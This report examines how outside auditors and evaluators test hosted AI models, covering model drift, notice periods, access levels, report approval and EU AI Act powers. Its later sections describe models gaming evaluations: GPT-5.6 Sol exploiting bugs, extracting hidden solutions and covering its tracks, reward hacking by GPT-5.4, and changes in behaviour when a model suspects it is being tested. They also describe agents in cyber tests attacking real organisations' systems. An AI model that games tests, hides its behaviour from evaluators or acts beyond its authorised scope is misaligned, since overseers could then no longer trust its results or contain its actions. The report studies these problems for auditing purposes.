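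The paper is also a single-author preprint. Facchini used Claude, one of the audited models, to draft much of the text and to help write the analysis scripts. The raw answers and the code are online, so others can check the calculations.

### Version drift and product drift

An audit can become out of date through version drift (a change in how the provider serves the model) or product drift (a change to the model itself, or its retirement). Facchini found a documented case of version drift at Anthropic, which redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. Product drift occurred at Google on 8 October 2026, when it began sending all requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

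OpenAI may have changed how it served gpt-4.1, or it may have served a different model under that name. An auditor often can't tell which happened from the answers alone. Facchini found no document that settles this and claims only that the answers under that name changed.

Facchini mainly argues that a bias can persist after the evidence for it goes out of date. Suppose a fund had bought an audit of mistral-large-2411 in September 2025, and the report had put the advantage for elite graduates at 0.23. A year later, the fund would have been using another model, possibly the successor with an effect of 0.51. The report would still be right that the fund's system favours elite graduates, but its figure would describe a model that Mistral no longer serves.

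This problem arises because the fund is responsible for its decisions but the provider controls the model. A fund that ran an open-weights model on its own computers would decide when to change the model, and could repeat the audit before changing it.

Facchini also argues that the provider's responses don't reveal when an audit has expired, which is too strong a claim for retired models. Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, requests for a retired model fail with an error, which a customer can hardly miss. Redirects are easier to overlook, but the study did not test whether a redirected response names the new model, because Facchini requested gemini-3.8-flash by name after Google's redirect.

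Earlier work had found large changes between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), when Chen et al. asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

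That paper also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The provider can update the model behind that name, so the reversal may have been product drift.

### How much notice providers give

To find out whether auditors could at least see changes coming, Facchini collected 43 passages from the public documents of six companies on 29 October 2026. One person classified them all, with help from a language model. The minimum notice before retirement ranged from none to six months:

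| Company | Stated minimum for generally available models | What happened to the audited models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 withdrawn, date of notice unknown |
| Google | None | 3.5 months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash |

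OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their policies. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4.1, GPT-4o and two smaller models on 14 January 2027. An August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* already included the six-month minimum. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason.

The case against Mistral is less certain. It deprecated mistral-large-2411 on 27 February 2026 and retired it on 31 May. But Facchini read the policy in October, and the current version gives a model released in April as an example. Mistral therefore wrote at least part of that version after the February notice, and the six-month promise may not have applied yet.

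More recently, on 29 September 2026, Mistral's *Changelog* listed a text-recognition model, OCR 4.0, as deprecated and due to retire the next day. The shortest notice period in Mistral's policy is one month, so Mistral also failed to give that much notice, unless it had told customers earlier by another route.

The end date also depends on the host. In June 2026, Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the same version of gpt-4.1 on its Azure cloud, three months before OpenAI's shutdown date for it.

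Providers can also shorten the notice they promise. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* now promises at least 60 days, but an older copy promised at least six months, with a footnote. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. Enterprise contracts, which are private, may differ.

Customers can avoid some changes by using a pinned identifier, which refers to one fixed version of a model. Many providers also offer aliases, which move to a newer model when one comes out. For example, "mistral-medium-latest" always means Mistral's newest generally available medium model. Mistral says that it makes no silent updates to generally available models. Anthropic makes a similar promise about its pinned versions, but excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings, so version drift is possible even with a pinned identifier.

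An auditor can also lose access to a model while other customers keep it. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. A new auditor asked to check someone else's findings on one of these models might be unable to query it, even though existing customers were still using it to make decisions.

### An audit that counts for a year

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools for employment decisions, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within one year of its use. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

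A New York audit dated 14 September 2025 would have been valid until September 2026. But by 1 June 2026, less than nine months after Facchini's first round, three of the four audited models were no longer available at the endpoints tested. None of the providers' notice periods lasts a full year, so a provider could announce a model's retirement the day after an audit and complete it well before the audit expired.

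New York's law covers hiring and promotion rather than investment, so the study doesn't show that a typical audit there would be wrong after a year. The law firm Fisher Phillips lists race, ethnicity and sex as the characteristics an audit must examine, so an audit would not cover the advantage for elite graduates. For gender, gpt-4.1 favoured women slightly and by almost the same amount in both years, with a d of 0.18 in 2025 and 0.22 in 2026.

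The risk is greater when a provider replaces the model. DeepSeek's old model favoured women with a d of 0.19, and its successor did so with a d of 0.54. If an employer's hiring tool changed in the same way a month after its audit, a rule that only required annual audits would not require another audit for eleven months.

### Better triggers and better records

Facchini proposes that every response should include the requested identifier, the name of the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system that served it. This would take providers little effort, and auditors could spot redirects without watching changelogs. The model name alone would not reveal version drift. Claude's effect, for example, rose from 0.71 to 0.88 while the reported name stayed the same. The fingerprint would have to change whenever the provider altered the filters, precision or default settings. Customers would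 also have to trust the provider to report it honestly, unless the hardware signed it.

A second proposal is to require a new audit when the model changes, not only after a fixed period. This works well for announced retirements. OpenAI publishes machine-readable shutdown dates, so an employer could set up automatic alerts. Version drift usually has no announced date, so the employer would need to check for it regularly using the change-detection methods described earlier.

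Audits triggered by model changes could become frequent. Google released four Flash models between 19 May and 2 September 2026, and redirected gemini-3.7-flash eight weeks after its release. Collecting Claude's 5,400 answers in October took only a little over an hour, but an independent auditor's review takes longer, and a same-day redirect leaves no time for it. A duty to re-audit would work best alongside a minimum notice period in the contract. The one-year limit would still be useful in case a change went unnoticed.

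Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models by testing the same property across a provider's successive releases. A buyer could learn from such an audit that the next model will probably favour elite graduates too. Auditors could not use it to predict how large the bias would be, or whether it would affect who gets funded or how much they get, as the DeepSeek models showed. They also could not use it to clear a model that the provider has not released yet. If a regulator needs to know how a particular employer's tool treats applicants today, the auditor still has to test the model that the tool is using.

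## Evaluations arranged with the developer

A developer can give an outside evaluator access that no customer gets. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit research group that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), a setup guide for OpenAI's coding harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

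Among other evaluators, Apollo Research looks for deception, Irregular tests skill at cyberattacks, and AISI covers several risks for the British government. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

Evaluators who arrange access with the developer depend on its goodwill more than a paying customer does. The developer chooses the version, the start date and the depth of access, and it may also want to approve the report.

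OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of cooperation. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own tests. In expert probing, specialists such as biologists try the model on their own problems and rate how much it helps. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's methods without running the tests themselves. OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss because the experiment involved training the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat that. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the reviewers' comments. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that a methodology review can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test.

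### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. The information covers the training data, the way the developer deploys the model, the results of its internal tests, and its safety measures. They combine all three into access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
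| AL1 | Outputs and chain of thought, versions without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, how the filters work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus token probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning and the filters' verdicts | AL1 plus sampling settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
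| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients (which show how small changes affect the output) and full access to the filters | AL2 plus full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. In their view, developers could offer AL2 today. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

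METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol counts as black-box in this scheme, although it included the raw chain of thought and a second version of the model.

Like "grey-box", these labels already mean different things in different papers. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, say they draw on the same three levels. But they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1.

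Time is often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues say that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, or about 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They rely instead on public benchmarks and simple prompts, which find only the obvious problems. More time also helps them avoid overstating a danger, since they can repeat a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it. But the developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, so the evaluators may describe a version that nobody will use.

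Deeper access can partly compensate for limited time. For instance, token probabilities let an evaluator reach a precise result with fewer samples. But a team with only five days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

### Which errors each kind of access reduces

| What the developer provides | Error it reduces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Random variation from sampling answers | The questions may be a poor sample |
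| Chain of thought | Mistaking a refusal or deliberate failure for inability | The model may not write down everything that affects its answer |
| Filters switched off | Underestimating what the model can do | Training may still make the model refuse |
| A version without refusal training | Underestimating what the model can do | Its weights differ from those on sale |
| Fine-tuning | Missing abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out | The result describes a modified model |
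| Activations | Missing signs that the model has recognised a test | Researchers may misread the signals |
| A version that stays available | Being unable to repeat a disputed test | The public service may have moved on |

Token probabilities can make a test much more precise. In Miller's example, using them to remove the variation from answer sampling narrows the 95% interval of a 400-question test from about ± 4.9 points to about ± 2.8. Without the probabilities, the auditor would need about 1,200 questions for the same precision. The method does little for tests of agents that work for hours, because their output is far longer than one token.

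Switching off a filter corrects a systematic error. In the invented security test, an evaluator who could do this would ask the 40 declined questions and get a single figure for the named model instead of a range from 70% to 80%.

The chain of thought matters most when a model might behave differently because it has recognised a test, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn some skills. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the reasoning that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed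 this reason to doubt the result.

To measure how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior, researchers have to edit its reasoning, not just read it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing passages about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the runs with the passages removed are closer to how o3 behaves with real users, the ordinary test understated the rate of covert actions by nearly half. The editing might have disturbed the model in other ways, but that is a less likely explanation because removing and inserting the passages had opposite effects.

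A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, which found written signs of awareness in 0.8% of cases and unwritten signs in the activations in 6.5%. Nobody can check the second figure against a known right answer, because it depends on a tool that translates activations into words or categories. Still, the finding suggests that a fall in written suspicion doesn't necessarily mean a model is recognising tests less often. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* leaves open what this means.

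### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make four main complaints about audits that rely on outputs alone:

- No auditor can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so rare failures and hidden triggers escape.
- The auditor can't test the filters separately from the model.
- The choice of questions can bias the result, and a developer that knows the questions can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault.
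- Explanations of why the model gave an answer are often unreliable.

An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the developer's own test results.

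Cen and Alur seem to take the other side, since they defend black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the design of an untrained model. Only tests of the finished model provide evidence about how it behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, cost relatively little, and work unchanged when the developer redesigns the model, so a regulator can apply one standard test to many systems.

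The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum but say it isn't always sufficient. For example, it can't show what a developer intended or whether the developer worked carefully. They describe how Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread more emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the resulting problems until about two years later. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about the weighting at the start.

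Sources disagree about whether a system behaves the same way under test as it does in use. Cen and Alur argue that human recruiters can hide their prejudices from an auditor, while the results of a black-box AI audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. The o3 experiment makes this claim hard to defend, and the guarantee also fails if a provider recognises the auditor's requests and treats them differently.

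How much access an auditor needs depends mostly on whether they want to prove that something happens or that it doesn't. If a hiring model gives different ratings to CVs that differ only in gender, the outputs prove it, and the weights would only help explain it. Facchini found the advantage for elite graduates using only an API. But if an evaluator asks a model for help with a weapon and gets none, the model may lack the knowledge, refuse to share it, conceal it, or need a better prompt. Only deeper access can narrow down these explanations.

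Apollo's May 2026 article, written with the auditing institute AVERI, applies this to loss of control, meaning AI systems that no one can stop. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. It also proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

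Parity is a useful rule because nobody has to define "sufficient" access in advance, but it fails if the internal testers didn't test thoroughly either. Apollo also has a commercial interest in deeper access. Three of its researchers co-wrote the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, and Casper co-wrote the paper on access levels, so these sources are less independent than they look.

Developers' main objection is security. An evaluator with token probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture. One with an unsafeguarded version could misuse it or lose control of the login. An evaluator that works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks:

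- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering
- bypassing of safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the work ends

Google supported the researchers' project, but the 39 experts they consulted included evaluators as well as developers. The researchers acknowledge a gap between publicly identified risks and merely possible ones, so it is hard to judge how often outside evaluators cause such harm.

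Much of this objection concerns copying the weights, which an evaluator rarely needs to do. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't take the weights away. Other precautions include temporary accounts that close automatically and logs of everything the evaluator does. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer evaluations on the developer's premises but consider them infeasible for now. These measures take staff time, which may be a bigger obstacle than the risk of theft for a developer close to a launch.

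### How much the reader must take on trust

Access levels describe what an evaluator can see and do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a second scale, AI Assurance Levels, which describes how much a reader can rely on the evaluator's conclusions. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the audit relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The paper considers this the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for the most advanced AI generally.

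At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer statements on trust and examines the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-4, the highest level, involves continuous checks strong enough to rule out serious deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is possible yet.

A high access level doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator could have full use of the weights and still have no proof that the developer serves customers the same weights. Conversely, an auditor who never sees the model's activations may still gain some assurance by learning a lot about the company from staff interviews and internal records.

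The paper also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically if any condition fails. For example, an auditor of gpt-4.1 could have written that the result holds only while a monthly check finds no change in the model's answers.

The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for the evaluation work. According to Charnock and colleagues, the developer must give the evaluator enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. The standard also recommends sharing system prompts, internal results and known weaknesses where relevant. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends fine-tuning access wherever customers can fine-tune the model. The main requirement sensibly ties access to the claim being assessed, but the developer and evaluator can easily disagree about what is "enough".

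In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. Embedding could solve the problem of limited time, because the evaluators would already know the systems when a new model arrived. It could also make them less independent if they come to rely on the company's staff and goodwill. Much depends on what the evaluators may see, who pays them, who can remove them and whether they may publish.

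### How test conditions change the result

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in the test instead of doing the work. According to OpenAI's playbook, the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded those successes.

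The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says the model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that counting the cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270. Tabbit (2026), a website that collects test results, gives a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate, and adds a third estimate of 71 hours with an interval of 13 to 11,400.

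The scoring rule therefore moved the estimate by a factor of at least 24. The interval around the lowest estimate, 5 to 40 hours, doesn't reach the middle estimate because it accounts for random variation but not the choice of rule. Neither extreme measures the model's skill well. Scoring every cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while scoring it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR considers none of the values reliable.

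A model's score also depends on its token budget. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, according to OpenAI's playbook. The playbook doesn't specify whether that means 59 percentage points or 59% more than before. Either way, the score at the lower budget is a poor guide to the most the model can do, and even the score at the higher budget is only a lower bound.

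A test that uses ten times as many tokens costs roughly ten times as much. OpenAI offers to pay its outside evaluators or give them free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. But the size of the subsidy could affect the finding, because an evaluator who runs out of credits stops the test early and reports the model as weaker than a longer test would have shown.

The playbook turns these lessons into advice on reporting. OpenAI asks evaluators to say which of three claims they are testing: how capable a model is, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. A comparison needs the same harness and budget for every model, while a test of capability needs the best harness available for that model. A test of safeguards should assume an attacker with realistic skill and resources. The report should then cover:

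- the tasks and the exact system, including its tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money
- the methods used to draw out the model's best performance
- checks for reward hacking, refusals, leaked answers, broken questions and deliberate underperformance, and how each confirmed case affected the score

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and works only 2% of the time, an attacker who can keep trying would expect to pay about $2,500 per success, which may be cheap relative to the damage done.

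This advice comes from OpenAI, whose models the evaluators are testing. Most of it isn't obviously self-serving, since stronger harnesses and larger budgets tend to make a model look more dangerous. But OpenAI also asks evaluators to include a test of its models with Codex, its own product. And its list of what to report omits four things a reader needs to judge an evaluation arranged with the developer: how long the evaluator had, what access the developer refused, who paid and who approved the text.

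### When tests reached outside systems

In July 2026, two evaluators lost control of cybersecurity tests. AISI had asked models from OpenAI and another developer to break into simulated networks. It had switched off the filters against cyberattacks to measure underlying capability, and allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. In 10 of AISI's 122 runs of the challenge, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, two of which OpenAI (2026) attributes to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no harm that AISI knew of.

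According to CyberScoop, AISI stressed that no model had escaped from a closed test environment, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't say what the agents could do on the open internet. AISI concedes in its report that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI hadn't seen the need for them in advance, partly because of how the developer had trained the models.

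Irregular's tests went wrong for a different reason. A set-up error left them connected to the internet, although Irregular had meant to keep them offline and had told the models they had no internet access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular was still investigating and had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

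A trial might not have revealed AISI's problem. Unauthorised action occurred in about 8% of the runs. If every run had carried that risk, a trial of ten runs would have had a 43% chance of showing no unauthorised action. The tests began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed strange data transfers three days later, and it then took about an hour to contain the activity.

These events suggest several terms for any agreement on high-risk tests:

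| Term | What happened in July 2026 | What the agreement could require |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | AISI's agents had no rules for the open internet | A list of permitted systems and actions, repeated in the model's instructions, with everything else forbidden |
| Isolation | Irregular's models had a connection that they shouldn't have had | A check of the network before each test, and a check that no invented target shares a real name |
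| Monitoring | AISI noticed after three days | Live monitoring that can block an action |
| Stop conditions | AISI ended its tests, and Irregular paused its own | A list of events that end the test, and a named person who can end it |
| Notification | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity | Deadlines for telling the developer, the authorities and anyone affected |

OpenAI said it would review its approach to most of these points. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI disabled access to the models for all users on the day of the discovery and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. Noqta, a technology website, reports that AISI has also promised finer network controls and monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen.

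Some of these terms make the tests less realistic. A model with no internet access can't fetch the tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. An evaluator could reduce this error by providing copies of common tools inside the closed network, or by allowing connections only to approved sites. Telling the agents to leave real people alone should have little effect on accuracy, because the task was to break into simulated networks.

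Security firms faced a similar problem with penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and find weak points. Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing the rules of engagement that testers and clients agree on in advance, which NIST described in 2008. A client can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. Likewise, neither OpenAI nor AISI could have given a model permission to attack somebody else's website, whatever their contract said. An evaluator who rents servers for such a test also needs to follow the cloud provider's rules, since the developer's consent doesn't bind the provider.

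A developer can also withdraw access after an incident. Anthropic said in a post of 31 August 2026 that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. A halt like this could leave an evaluator unable to finish a test already under way. The two parties should therefore agree in advance whether the same model version will be available afterwards, whether the lost days count towards the agreed time, and whether the evaluator can publish partial results.

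### Who approves the report

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR put a similar notice on its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it tested under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one of them, evaluators may publish their work for noncommercial research or education if they have OpenAI's written approval and disclose no confidential information without permission. A model's outputs count as confidential until OpenAI releases the model to the public. If OpenAI decided not to release a model, perhaps because the tests went badly, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to publish any of its outputs.

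In another extract, the terms of the agreement are themselves confidential. An evaluator might therefore need permission to tell readers what access it had, though Casper and colleagues consider that information necessary for interpreting any audit. Before signing, the evaluator should settle whether it can disclose its access.

A third extract is more generous because it exempts research based on the public version of a model and lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. Under those terms, an evaluator could repeat a test on the public endpoint after release and publish the result without approval, though the filters there might hide what the earlier test found.

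OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a right of approval makes published reports harder to interpret, because readers can't see what the developer stopped. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious faults in four. If the developers approved all six favourable reports but only two of the four critical ones, the public would see faults in a quarter of the models instead of 40%. Nothing published shows that OpenAI does this, and it did approve a report that a model had cheated at the highest rate METR had recorded. In the same report, METR praised OpenAI for detecting and disclosing the model's misbehaviour. The praise may well be sincere, but readers would have more reason to trust it if OpenAI hadn't had the power to block the report.

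*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The public could get a redacted version of the report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one. A contract could give the developer a fixed period, say ten working days, to point out errors and secrets. The evaluator would then be free to publish, marking each redaction.

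## Rights of access in law and in terms of service

An outside auditor's access to a hosted model can rest on a legal power, a contract with the developer or an ordinary customer account. A regulator with a legal power can demand access. If a statute or a code the developer has signed requires it to hire an auditor, that rule and the contract determine the auditor's access. A researcher with an ordinary account has only the permissions in the terms of service, which the provider wrote and can change.

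### The European Commission's power to evaluate a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power of this kind over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model on either of two grounds:

- The information that the developer has supplied is not enough to show whether it complies with the Act.
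- The office wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

The second ground covers only models classed as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on such models assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be affected. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

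The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can then ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

These requests go to the model's "provider", which in the Act means the company that puts the model on the market, usually the developer. It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 92 against a host that runs someone else's open-weight model. The question matters because a fault may exist only at one host, as the comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts showed.

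The Commission set out the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Apollo Research wants similar parity with employees for outside evaluators, but the Commission can enforce its access.

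The Commission can also set a minimum speed and throughput, which affects how small an error bar an auditor can achieve in the time available. In the earlier example, an interval of ± 1 point took about 8,000 questions. Asking each question ten times would take five and a half days at ten requests a minute, or 80 minutes at 1,000 requests a minute.

Another rule lets the Commission require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the evaluation, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This makes it harder for a developer to learn the test questions and train on them. The Commission would then need to keep its own careful records, since neither side could use the developer's logs to settle a dispute about the model's answers.

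The developer has to set up the access, so it knows when an evaluation is under way and could give the Commission a well-run copy of the model while customers get a worse one. The regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", but it doesn't expressly require the tested service to match the public one. The Commission could check this by inspecting the hosting computers, or by buying an ordinary account and using the substitution tests described earlier to compare its answers with those from the evaluation.

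The regulation also does not expressly require a developer to keep the model unchanged during an evaluation, though the Commission could make this a condition of its request. The regulation does not require evaluators to state how uncertain their results are, either.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators have such contracts. METR and Apollo, for example, have both tested unreleased OpenAI models by arrangement. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but a strict reading would leave the Commission few experts to choose from. Developers can object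 to an expert. Experts must protect business secrets, so they can't freely publish what they find.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The European Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

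### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before these powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but they had not begun to discuss access. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos, although it has no regulation to enforce.

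In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient.

The first formal step was a round of written questions in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the AI Office.

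The European Commission sent out two sets of questions. One concerned copyright and training data. The other covered security, monitoring after release and the use of outside evaluators. It went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how to run an external evaluation along with the questions.

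On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about that summer's accidents. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

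Whether the Act covers such accidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market.

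This argument matters to auditors because the most dangerous version of a model may be one that is not on sale. If the exemption is broad, the Commission's access could begin only at release. The gap is narrower for developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, because signatories recognise that risk assessment should also cover development before release.

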